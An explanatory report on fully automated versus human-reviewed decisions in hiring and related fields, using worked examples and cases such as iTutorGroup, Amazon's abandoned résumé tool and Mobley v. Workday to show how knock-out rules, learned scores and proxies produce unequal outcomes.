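# Automated decisions in hiring, education pricing and criminal justice: documented failures and what human review can fix

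## What makes a decision fully automated

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that follows from the output of software, such as a rejected job application, a higher price for a course or a longer stay in prison. The software can be as simple as a set of predefined rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers such systems as well as those that use AI. The decision is fully automated if the output takes effect before anyone able to change it has looked at the case. Some decisions commonly thought to be automated don't meet this definition because such a person looked at the case first, while some that organizations describe as human do.

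This report covers decisions in three areas. Employers screen job applicants. Education sellers, colleges and lenders set prices, aid and loan terms. Some colleges use an enrollment algorithm, a model that predicts which admitted students will enroll at which price and helps set their aid. Courts, prisons and police use risk assessment tools, scoring methods that estimate a person's chance of reoffending, missing court or committing violence. The report does not cover face recognition or the systems that welfare agencies use to detect fraud.

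Organizations automate because of volume, cost and consistency. In its *Key findings* on automated recruitment, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts. At five minutes a file, one recruiter would need about 21 working weeks to read them all. Software processes them overnight and applies the same criteria to every file. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, the law scholars Solove and Matsumi accept that people often decide badly, but object that automation can lose essential details of a person's life when it turns them into quantifiable data.

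### One application, from form to rejection

Suppose Maria Novak applies for a customer support job at a company that has 2,000 applications for 50 posts. Her online form shows that she has the right to work in the country, three years of call-center experience, a 40-minute commute and an eight-month gap between jobs. She spent the gap caring for her father, but the form has no field where she can explain this.

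The software first checks her right to work. This check is a knock-out rule, a fixed condition that rejects a person whatever else the file says. Maria passes. Next, a program turns the rest of the form into a score. The company has derived a formula from the records of past employees, and the formula estimates the chance that a new hire will stay for a year:

*z* = −0.5 + 0.3 × (years of experience) − 0.02 × (minutes of commute) − 0.6 × (1 for a gap of over six months, otherwise 0)

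chance of staying = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

For Maria, *z* is −0.5 + 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.6, or −1.0, and the chance comes to 27%. Her score is 27.

To turn scores into rejections, the company also has to choose a cut-off, the score at which the outcome changes. *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, a set of course notes, gives a probability of 0.5 as a frequent choice, but that is a convention. This company chose 40 because about 300 applicants score at least that high, which is about as many as its recruiters can interview. Maria scores below 40, so the software marks her file "rejected" and sends her a prewritten email at two in the morning. Without the deduction for the gap, she would have scored 40 and gone through.

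Her path is an ordinary one. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes the same sequence of form, analysis, score and threshold, with a possible rejection before any recruiter can review the application. A person could have stepped in at four points:

- Before Maria applied, when the company chose the questions, the formula and the cut-off. Those choices affected every applicant, but nobody making them had her file. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* does not count design work as involvement in a decision, because it happens long before there is a decision about anyone in particular.
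- After the program computed the score and before it marked the file. A recruiter could have opened the application, noticed the gap and phoned her.
- Between the mark and the email. The company could hold each night's rejections until a recruiter has gone through them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a classification of the ways people take part in running AI systems, put a batch check like this in the same class as live supervision. The delay makes no difference to them so long as somebody can intervene before the output takes effect.
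- After the email. In the UK Maria could contest the rejection and ask for a person to take a second look, as the ICO explains. By then she is already out of the running, and she has to find out that software rejected her before she can think of asking.

Only the middle two count as review when judging whether a decision was fully automated. An appeal can correct a decision, sometimes quickly, but only after it has taken effect.

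### Written rules and learned models

Two kinds of software processed Maria's file. One applied a knock-out rule, which somebody at the company wrote and anyone can read and dispute. A textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describes this as translating existing rules into code, with no obvious role for machine learning. Programmers can still make mistakes or fill gaps in a vague policy with their own choices. The code also can't take into account a fact that nobody anticipated, and Maria's reason for the gap in her employment would be such a fact under any rule about gaps.

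The company built the scoring formula differently, from the records of, say, 5,000 past employees, noting whether each stayed a year. A fitting procedure then searched for the weights that brought the predicted chances of staying as close as possible to what had happened. The company froze those weights and now applies them to new applicants. Nobody at the company decided that a gap should subtract 0.6. If managers in earlier years made life hard for people returning from a career break, and those people quit, the weight lowers Maria's score as a result.

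What the model learns to predict also matters. It can learn to copy past human decisions, such as which applicants recruiters shortlisted, or to predict an outcome, such as which employees stayed. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan see a different danger in each. Copying reproduces the old judgments, faults included, while making them look objective. A model can also match those judgments without using the same criteria. Software that rewards sophisticated vocabulary, for example, may agree fairly well with human essay graders without checking whether the essay makes sense. Predicting an outcome avoids these problems only if the outcome is a good one to aim at, and organizations tend to pick whatever they have data on. Police forces, for instance, have records of arrests, but many crimes never lead to one.

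Whether a decision was automated is a separate question from whether software learned the rule from data. A clerk can use a learned formula by adding up points on a paper form, and a computer can apply a rule that a committee wrote by hand.

UK law defines automated decisions differently. Under the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, the rules on automated decisions do not cover a rejection triggered by a yes-or-no question about an essential requirement, because a human set the required answer in advance and the software only enforces it. This is partly reasonable, since the employer did make a choice. But an applicant who ticked the wrong box by accident is, like Maria, rejected without anyone reading the file, so this report counts the rejection as an automated decision with no review.

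### No review, nominal review and advisory use

The amount of human judgment in a decision comes in three grades.

A decision has no review if the system's output takes effect before anyone who can change it has looked at the case, as happened with Maria's rejection.

In nominal review, a person signs off on the output but almost never changes it. For example, a recruiter might open a list of 1,700 proposed rejections, select them all and click "confirm". Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, named this "quasi-automation" and observed that it can help a company escape rules that apply only where no human takes part.

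In advisory use, a person makes the decision and treats the tool's output as one piece of information among several. A recruiter reads Maria's form, sees the 27, calls her about the gap and invites her to an interview. That invitation is an override, a reviewer's decision that departs from the tool's output.

An organization's flow chart will not show whether a person's review is nominal or the person is using the system's output as advice. Baum and Laux distinguish a "gate", a person without whom no decision can be issued, from a "switch", a person who can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. The distinction helps identify where people can intervene. But a required sign-off is a gate however routine it has become, so the recruiter who clicks "confirm" 1,700 times and the recruiter who phones Maria hold the same position. Baum and Laux acknowledge that a person in the right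 position also needs the information, capacity and authority to make use of it. A switch has a further weakness, because if the recruiter can veto rejections until midnight but never logs in, nobody reviews them.

The same tool can also automate decisions to different degrees for different people. In an example from the ICO, a manager sees every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. The manager reads the green files carefully, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The rating is advisory for the green candidates, while the red candidates get only nominal review. The degree of automation should therefore be judged for the disputed outcome rather than for the tool as a whole. That outcome is usually a rejection, the kind of decision that gets the least attention.

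Organizations often misjudge how automated their decisions are. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from just over 30 employers who volunteered to talk. Most believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence pointed to "solely" automated decisions, the legal term for those without meaningful human involvement. The sample cannot show how common this error is across the economy, though employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably not the most careless. The EDPS recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

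### Questions that sort a case

Four questions are enough to place most decisions:

1. Did anyone able to change the outcome see the file before the outcome took effect?
2. How long did that person have?
3. What did they see besides the score?
4. How often did outcomes differ from the score?

If the answer to question 1 is no, the decision had no review. A clerk who sees every file but cannot change a status is not a reviewer. Spot checks count as review only for the files that someone pulled. If a company checks one rejection in 20, the other 19 applicants had no review.

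The remaining questions distinguish nominal review from advisory use. Wagner proposed seven signs of quasi-automation that overlap with these questions and also cover the reviewer's qualifications, the support they get and whether they are blamed when the system fails.

The time available for each review is the easiest factor to calculate. A recruiter who must confirm 1,700 rejections in a seven-hour day has about 15 seconds for each, which is enough to read a name and a score but not to consider an eight-month gap in a résumé. Wagner cites an estimate that border guards in the EU have 12 seconds per traveler, and doubts that they get much longer to assess an automated system's output.

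The information a reviewer sees limits what they can correct. If the screen shows only "27, below cut-off", the recruiter can only agree or guess. If it also shows Maria's form, the deductions for her commute and the gap, and her phone number, the recruiter can call and learn that she spent the gap caring for her father.

The frequency of overrides is the hardest of these measures to interpret. Suppose the recruiter reversed 4 of the 1,700 rejections, or 0.2%. Wagner would take such a low rate as a strong sign that the human has too little real say. But an accurate tool also produces few overrides, and a reviewer who overrides constantly may be making decisions worse. The rate is meaningful only when considered with the time and information the reviewer had. If the recruiter saw only a score and spent 15 seconds on it, 0.2% suggests automatic approval of the software's decisions, but after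 ten minutes with a full file, it might reflect honest agreement. Overrides of rejections and approvals should also be counted separately. If the same recruiter turned down 60 of the 300 people above the cut-off, the overall override rate would be 3.2%, which would hide how rarely the recruiter reversed a rejection.

When an organization kept no record of overrides, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a review was nominal or advisory, in which case the correct classification is "unknown."

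### Measures of unequal outcomes

The grades describe who looked at a decision. Five other terms describe whom the decision hurt and how a tool's errors are distributed. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A permitted piece of data that partly stands in for a protected trait, such as race | One ethnic group makes up 90% of one ZIP code and 10% of the next, so a price that varies by ZIP code varies largely by ethnicity |
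| Disparate impact | A neutral-looking practice that falls harder on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it | A lifting test passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women |
| Rate ratio | How often an outcome befalls one group, divided by how often it befalls another | An employer rejects 30% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones, a ratio of 1.5 |
| False positive rate | Among people who did not go on to do the predicted thing, the share whom the tool flagged | Of 200 defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged 50, a rate of 25% |
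| Calibration | The property that a given score means the same actual risk in every group | Among people who scored 7, 40 of 100 in each group reoffended |

Proxies are a common cause of disparate impact. Maria's company never asked about ethnicity, but if mostly one group lives near its office, a deduction for every minute of commuting will penalize other groups more. Some writers, including Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, also use "proxy" for a stand-in target, such as arrests in place of crimes. That is a separate problem, and the word does not have that meaning here.

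Rate ratios depend on which outcome is counted. The employer in the table rejects older applicants 1.5 times as often as younger ones. For the same applicants, 70% of the older group and 80% of the younger group get through, a ratio of 0.875, which makes the disparity look much smaller.

The false positive rate and calibration are easy to confuse because both compare predictions with what happened, but they are calculated over different groups. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had flagged. To check calibration, one counts how many people with the same score reoffended. Defendants who would not reoffend have most reason to worry about the false positive rate, while a judge who sees a score of 7 needs to know whether a 7 means the same thing for every defendant.

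## Rejecting job applicants by fixed rules

Most employers that use knock-out rules apply them through an applicant tracking system (ATS), a program that collects applications and records how far each one gets. When setting up a vacancy, a recruiter can add conditions such as a bachelor's degree, three years of experience, no employment gap longer than six months, or a "yes" to the question "Can you work weekends?"

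The software then checks each application as it arrives. Yes-or-no answers need no interpretation. To find an employment gap, the software takes the dates from the form or résumé and subtracts the end date of one job from the start date of the next. If one job ended in March and the next began in November, the gap is eight months, so the application fails the condition and the applicant gets a standard rejection email, as Maria Novak did.

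Employers can set their hiring software to send failed applications to a recruiter or to reject them without human review, according to *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?* by Enhancv, a résumé-software company that interviewed 25 US recruiters in September and October 2025. Applicants see the same question on the form under either setting.

A knock-out rule is harsher than a deduction from a score. Two more years of experience would have exactly offset the deduction for Maria's gap, but under a six-month knock-out rule, even 20 more years would not have helped. Rules that search for keywords can also miss skills that applicants have. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026), a paper on automated recruitment, describes systems that look for fixed terms and treat a skill as missing if the applicant words it differently. For example, an applicant who writes that she "calmed angry callers" can fail a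 search for "conflict resolution".

### How reasonable rules add up

Suppose a hospital wants to hire appointment schedulers. Of the 1,000 people who apply, 200 could do the job well. The hospital sets four rules, each for a sensible reason. The table covers only the 200 qualified applicants, and all the numbers are invented.

| Rule | Reason for it | Reach the rule | Rejected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
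| Bachelor's degree | Suggests good writing | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Three years in a similar job | Less training | 140 | 35 | 105 |
| No gap over six months | Recent practice | 105 | 21 | 84 |
| Résumé names the hospital's scheduling program | Can start at once | 84 | 28 | 56 |

Each rule rejects at most a third of the qualified applicants who reach it, but together the rules reject 144 of the 200, or 72%. The recruiter still has 56 qualified applicants for a few posts and has no reason to think anything is wrong.

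The number of applicants who pass every rule depends on how much the groups rejected by each rule overlap. The table assumes that failing one rule makes an applicant neither more nor less likely to fail another. Applied separately to all 200 qualified applicants, the four rules would reject 60, 50, 40 and about 67 people. About 133 applicants would pass all four rules if those groups overlapped as much as possible, and none would if they overlapped as little as possible.

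An employer who relies on the system's log can also overestimate how many more applicants would pass without a given rule. The log would list 21 rejections under the gap rule, but dropping that rule would let only 14 of those people through, because the last rule would reject the other 7. Running old applications through the system again with the rule switched off is a better check.

Employers tend to accumulate such rules by adding new requirements to old postings. *Hidden Workers*, by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, reports a survey of executives in which 72% of employers said they reused the existing posting, or changed it only slightly, when they advertised a middle-skill job. Many of the requirements can't be essential, since 47% of the executives said that half or fewer of their recent middle-skill hires met every requirement in the posting.

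### How common automatic filters are

*Hidden Workers*, which Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture published in September 2021, is still the usual source for claims about automatic filters, although its data are old. The team surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020, and 8,720 workers in May and June. About half of the workers were "hidden workers", people who could work or work more but whom hiring processes tend to overlook. The other half had been hidden workers but had since found work.

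Among employers that used software to rank or filter candidates, 48% filtered out middle-skill candidates with an employment gap of more than six months. Fuller and colleagues describe this widely cited figure, the most cited from their survey, as almost half the companies surveyed, but they didn't put the question to companies that didn't use software this way. About 63% of employers had such software, and nearly all of those used it to rank or filter candidates, so probably a little under 30% of all employers filtered out candidates for such a gap.

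Two other figures are often misreported. The survey asked employers whether their own process filtered out people who could do the job but didn't fit the exact criteria. For high-skill jobs, 88% said yes, as did 94% for middle-skill jobs. These percentages count employers, including those who answered "sometimes", and don't measure how many applicants were filtered out. The other figure is the estimate of 27 million hidden workers in the United States. Of these, 63% were part-timers who could work more hours, and another third weren't looking for a job. The World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are 'hiding' candidates from recruiters* (2021) nevertheless presents all 27 million as people whom automated systems keep out of full-time work. The narrowest version of the team's model gave 12.3 million. The rest came from adding people who might move into full-time work, some of them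 only if barriers such as childcare disappeared.

The newer evidence is weaker and suggests that automatic rejection is used more narrowly. In Enhancv's 2025 interviews with 25 recruiters, 84% used knock-out questions, mostly about work permits, licenses and location. One recruiter estimated that a question about residence and visa sponsorship removed about 30% of applicants for technical posts. Only two had a system that rejected people based on résumé content, such as a match score below 75%. Enhancv also disputes the popular claim that software rejects 75% of résumés before anyone sees them, because it found no source for the figure. Twenty-five recruiters are too few to estimate a national rate, and Enhancv sells résumé templates, so it has an interest in how people think these systems work.

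The two sources conflict less than they appear to. The executives described filters, which may hide an applicant's file without formally rejecting it, while the recruiters were asked about rejection. Neither research team inspected any system's settings, and the employers who spoke to the ICO often misjudged how automated their own decisions were.

Many applications also go unread even though no rule rejected them. Some recruiters told Enhancv that they stop reading once they have enough strong candidates. Oregon State Ecampus' *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025), a university careers page, argues that software effectively rejects applicants when it puts their files where nobody will look. That seems right when a score determines the reading order, as in the practice at issue in the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*. But if a recruiter reads applications in order of arrival and stops after 300, applicant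 301 goes unreviewed without any automated decision.

### The iTutorGroup case

iTutorGroup was the brand name of three companies that sold online English lessons to students in China. They hired thousands of tutors in the United States each year, according to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The EEOC (2022) sued them in May of that year, alleging that they had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The online form asked for a date of birth, so the alleged rule needed only two facts about each person:

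reject if (female and age ≥ 55) or (male and age ≥ 60)

According to the EEOC's complaint, as reported by the trade publication HR Dive, an applicant gave her real birth date and got an immediate rejection. About a day later she applied again, changing only her birth date to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. She took the matter to the EEOC, which alleged that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. The rejections took place in March and April 2020, according to *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a note to clients from the law firm Seyfarth.

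The companies settled for $365,000, or less than $1,825 per rejected applicant. The *Consent Decree* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York records that they denied all the allegations and maintained that the tutors were independent contractors, whom the law against age discrimination in employment would not protect. The decree contains no admission and no findings of fact. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the court had planned to consider the tutors' legal status first and the rejected applications second. The parties settled before the second stage, so the court never examined the software, which, if the allegations are true, rejected applicants without review.

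Seyfarth points out that the complaint describes only a form that asked for birth dates and software that rejected people above certain ages. The complaint doesn't mention AI or machine learning, and the alleged rule requires neither. Many reports still called this the agency's first case about AI discrimination in hiring. The agency's chair, Charlotte Burrows, encouraged that reading when she announced the lawsuit by linking it to a new initiative on AI.

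### What a reviewer could have done

If the rule was as alleged, a reviewer hired to catch the software's mistakes would have approved all 200 of iTutorGroup's rejections, however carefully they checked each birth date against the rule. The software would have applied company policy correctly every time. For example, it would have rejected a 57-year-old woman because she was over the company's age limit.

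To help, the reviewer would have needed the authority to question the policy itself, or access to someone who had it. Even then, overriding 200 rejections one by one would have been a poor remedy, because deleting one line could fix the fault. Someone with that authority had to check the rule before it went live, or notice that everyone on a list of rejected applicants was over 55.

The settlement forbids the companies to screen tutors by age or sex. They also may not ask for a birth date, which the rule needed, before making a job offer, although they may ask whether an applicant is over 18. The companies had stopped hiring in the United States by the time of the settlement. If they start again, they must interview the people they allegedly rejected, and the EEOC will monitor them for at least five years (EEOC, 2023).

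### Testing with paired applications

Some rules are visible to anyone who reads the job advertisement. In 2022 and 2023 the US Department of Justice settled with 30 employers over their use of a student recruiting site run by the Georgia Institute of Technology, for combined penalties of over $1.6 million. According to Seyfarth, the case began when a student with permanent residence complained about a paid internship open only to US citizens, and investigators then found dozens more such postings. In many cases the site also blocked students from applying, so there was no application for anyone to review. The case required neither AI nor a special test, because the employers had published the restriction.

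An applicant can test for a hidden rule with a paired application, submitting the same file twice with one detail changed. If the outcomes differ, that detail is the likely reason. The iTutorGroup applicant did this with her birth date. Researchers have long used the same method, called a correspondence audit, to measure discrimination by employers. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, call it the gold standard for showing that a trait caused a difference in treatment, because everything relevant to the job stays the same.

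Such studies are usually large because recruiters are inconsistent. If an employer invites 10% of equally good applicants at random, a pair of applications will show a rejection followed by an invitation 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), even if the changed detail made no difference. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), researchers sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job postings across the United States, with four randomly generated résumés per posting and names that signaled race and gender.

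A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so a few applications can expose it. After the changed file gets through, the tester should send the original again, because a second rejection makes it unlikely that the first was bad luck. The tester can then find the cutoff by halving the range of possible values with each new application. If a system accepts a 40-year-old and rejects a 65-year-old with the same file, rejection starts at one of 25 ages, so finding the cutoff takes at most five more applications.

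The test can miss a rule in two ways:

- The file may fail another rule. If an applicant to the hospital above has no degree, changing the length of their employment gap makes no difference, because the system rejects both versions. The tester should start from a file that passes everything else.
- The rule may be neutral on its face. A gap rule treats men and women with the same gap alike, so changing only the applicant's sex reveals nothing. It can still have a disparate impact if more women than men take time out to care for relatives. To find that, the employer has to compare how many men and women the rule rejects.

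An employer can run these tests on its own system with invented applicants, before any real person applies. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models to write the résumés and then change one trait at a time. Their trial had 100 base candidates, five jobs and nine variants. It tested software that ranks candidates, where small shifts are harder to interpret. One borderline result was for the neutral baseline, which had no demographic change, so a tester needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

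Paired tests are most useful where an organization keeps no record of its filters. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the public employment agency Barcelona Activa using about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Staff search a commercial database with filters that include age and sex, read the resulting profiles and choose a shortlist. The software's output is advisory only for candidates who appear in the results, because nobody reviews those a filter removes. The agency doesn't record which filters its staff used or which candidates those filters excluded.

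The data contain nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Filters may have excluded them, but older people may also never have been registered, or their records may have been removed before the audit. Candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group, so a general reluctance to shortlist older people is a less likely explanation. How much review, if any, the missing group received is unknown. Registering two otherwise identical candidates, aged 54 and 56, would show whether the system treats them differently now, but not what happened to candidates between 2017 and 2022.

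## Ranking job applicants by learned scores

Some employers rank applicants using software that has learned from past applications how to score them. Such a score can be the sum of thousands of small weights, so it is much harder to understand and dispute than a fixed rule.

### From old résumés to a ranked list

Maria Novak's score came from a form with a few fields, but a program can also learn from whole résumés. Suppose a company has 1,000 résumés from past applicants for a technical job and knows which of them it hired. A program breaks each résumé into pieces it can count, such as words, job titles and colleges. It gives a positive weight to pieces that are more common in the résumés of people the company hired than in the others, and a negative weight to pieces that are less common. When a new application arrives, the program adds up the weights of the pieces in it, turns the sum into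 a score and ranks the applicants from highest score to lowest.

Other products compare the résumé with the job posting and grade how well the skills match. Such a program may have learned that "calmed angry callers" and "conflict resolution" describe the same skill, which a search for fixed keywords would miss. Learned scores work less well for unusual applicants. Walsh (2019), in *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Pick Your Employees*, gives Stanford management scholar Adina Sterling's example of an improv comedian who applies for a sales job. A hiring manager might recognize the comedian's potential, but a program probably wouldn't, since few of the salespeople it learned from will have done improv.

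### Where recruiters stop reading

Suppose the company Maria Novak applied to drops its cut-off of 40 and gives its recruiter a ranked list of all 2,000 applicants. The recruiter has time to read 300 applications. Maria's score of 27 puts her well below number 300, so nobody opens her file. Five weeks later the company fills the last post and sends the standard rejection to everyone still on the list. The software never marked her "rejected", but she is no better off than under the cut-off. The recruiter used the score as advice for the top 300 applicants, but nobody reviewed the other 1,700.

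Nobody chose this cut-off, and it changes with the number of applicants. If only 600 people with the same mix of scores had applied, the recruiter would have read half the list. The recruiter would therefore read the résumé of an applicant slightly above the middle in a quiet month but not in a busy one, even if the résumé and score were the same.

A small bias in the scores matters more when a recruiter reads less of the list. In the invented example below, a scoring flaw lowers every score in group B by three points. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the averages are 50 for group A and 47 for group B.

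| Lowest score the recruiter reads | Share of group A read | Share of group B read | Rate ratio (B to A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 60 | 16% | 10% | 0.61 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.47 |

A three-point difference in score would be hard to notice in any one application. But if the recruiter reads only applications that scored 70 or more, an application from group B is less than half as likely to be read as one from group A.

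### How proxies get into a score

Take the company with 1,000 old résumés again. Men sent 800 of them and women 200. Both groups were equally qualified, but recruiters hired 20% of the men and only 10% of the women. Forty of the women had the word "women's" somewhere on their résumé, usually in the name of a club or team, and the company hired four of them. It hired 176 of the 960 people whose résumés did not contain the word. A simple program sets the weight of the word by comparing the odds of being hired with it and without it:

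weight = ln[(4/36) / (176/784)] ≈ −0.7

This is slightly more than the 0.6 that Maria lost for her employment gap, and it would lower a score of 40 to 25. The program has no field for sex, but the word is a proxy for it.

The penalty in this example comes from the recruiters' past decisions, not from the small number of women. If the company had hired 20% of the women too, the word would have a weight of exactly zero, even though men sent four out of five résumés. The small number of women can itself cause a penalty if the system instead rates how closely a new résumé resembles the typical old one. Such a system treats a word that appears on 4% of résumés as unusual, however fairly recruiters treated the people who used it.

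Deleting the word helps less than one might expect. Suppose 30% of the men and 10% of the women wrote that they "executed" a project. By the same calculation, "executed" gets a weight of about +0.1, although it is unrelated to skill. That weight is small, but a program that weighs each word separately will find many others like it, and ten of them together outweigh the deleted word. A more careful fitting method would account for the overlap between the words, but it would still choose the combination that best reproduces the old decisions, including their preference for men.

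### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

The best-known example is a recruiting tool that Amazon has since abandoned. The Reuters investigation *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five people familiar with the project. Amazon began building the programs in 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

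Amazon trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It gave little weight to technical skills that most applicants shared, such as writing code, and favored verbs more typical of male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Dastin does not say whether the models predicted who got hired or measured resemblance to past résumés, so it is unclear how much of the bias came from recruiters' choices and how much from the shortage of women among past applicants.

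Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral, but the people who spoke to Reuters said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Retellings often leave out that the tool also frequently recommended unqualified people for all kinds of posts, and that its results were close to random. In Walsh's account, Amazon saw the bias a year into the experiment and quietly closed the program. In Dastin's account, the company spent longer than that trying to repair it, and executives gave up because they had lost hope for the project as a whole. Amazon might have found it harder to abandon a tool that found good engineers but ranked women too low.

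Accounts differ on how far recruiters relied on the ratings. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. These statements could both be true, since the tool was partly meant to search the web for promising people who had not applied. By the sources' account, recruiters treated the recommendations as advice, but it is unknown whether anyone looked at the candidates the tool ranked low. The case is good evidence of how a model picks up proxies, but it is poor evidence of harm from an automated decision, since Reuters identified no one who lost a job because of the tool.

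Amazon's staff found the problem because they could see the weights and the ratings. An outsider would have had little chance of finding it. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Reuters that candidates might never know an employer was using such software, which would make it very hard for them to sue.

### Mobley v. Workday: more than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and the case has become the main US test of learned hiring scores. Thousands of organizations use Workday's software for personnel work, including job applications. The rulings so far concern which claims may go ahead, and no court has found that any Workday tool discriminated against Mobley or anyone else.

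Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, experience in finance, IT support and customer service, and a history of anxiety and depression. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegation that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, and its requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

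He suspected software because of the timing of the emails. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* repeats his account of another rejection that arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning. It also says that some rejections came within minutes, but the fastest one in the court's order took 55 minutes.

A rejection 55 minutes after a midnight application is fairly good evidence that no recruiter read the file, but much weaker evidence of a biased score. An ordinary knock-out question about a license or location would produce the same email at the same hour. The number of rejections is not decisive either. If each application has a 2% chance of leading to an interview, about 13% of people who send 100 applications will get no interviews. Mobley argues that his chances should have been far better because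 he met the requirements every time, but no court has yet tested that claim.

His complaint also describes how software could take account of race and age without asking about either. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and a graduation date of 1995. Many of the jobs also required a personality test or other assessment, and he says people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on them.

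### The "agent" theory

US laws against job discrimination apply mainly to employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. His lawyers relied on the laws' definition of "employer", which includes "any agent of" one. Employers have traditionally decided whom to reject and whom to interview. If they delegate those decisions to Workday's software, the lawyers argued, Workday is their agent and is liable for discrimination just as they would be.

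Judge Rita Lin accepted this theory in July 2024, at a stage when a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they amount to a plausible claim. In her view, the test is which function an employer hands over, regardless of whether people or programs carry it out. She asked Workday's lawyers to consider a vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, then sells it to unsuspecting employers. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the law doesn't reach the vendor either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

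The theory does not cover all software used in hiring. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the makers of the spreadsheet and of the email program that delivers the rejections are not agents, because their products take no part in choosing whom to hire. By that reasoning, a vendor whose software only carries out an employer's own fixed rule, like the age limit alleged against iTutorGroup, would probably not be an agent either. Mobley's midnight emails could have come from software that applies a fixed rule or a learned score, so his lawyers will need other evidence to show that a learned score was used.

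Lin dismissed three other parts of the case. The first was the claim that Workday was an employment agency, which Lin rejected because Workday did not find candidates for employers. The second was that Workday meant to discriminate. Mobley had given no facts to suggest this, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them, but he may ask to revive the claim if evidence turns up. The third was that Workday had aided its customers' discrimination in breach of California law. Mobley had not said which employers discriminated or how Workday knew of it, but Lin let him rewrite that claim. The claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability remained.

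### The age claim and its 15,000 members

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a lawsuit that people have to join individually. Applicants could join if they were 40 or over, had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and had allegedly been denied a recommendation by its AI. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for provisional approval as a low bar, and the only immediate effect was that possible members would be notified of the suit.

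Workday told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that the collective might have hundreds of millions of members (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The 1.1 billion figure does not show how many of those rejections an AI score influenced. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective.

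The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes Candidate Skills Match, one of the disputed tools. The tool extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, compares them, and shows the employer a grade of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also return "pending" or "unable to score". Employers can switch it off.

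Workday argued that such a grade is not a recommendation, apparently because its system cannot reject anyone unless the employer takes some part. Lin replied that the claim was broader than automatic rejection. If the grades put older applicants at a disadvantage, those applicants competed on unequal terms, no matter how much weight each employer gave the grade. An employer who reads every file and uses the grade only as advice could therefore still contribute to that disadvantage, so having a person make the final decision would not fully answer such a claim.

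### The order of June 22, 2026, and later developments

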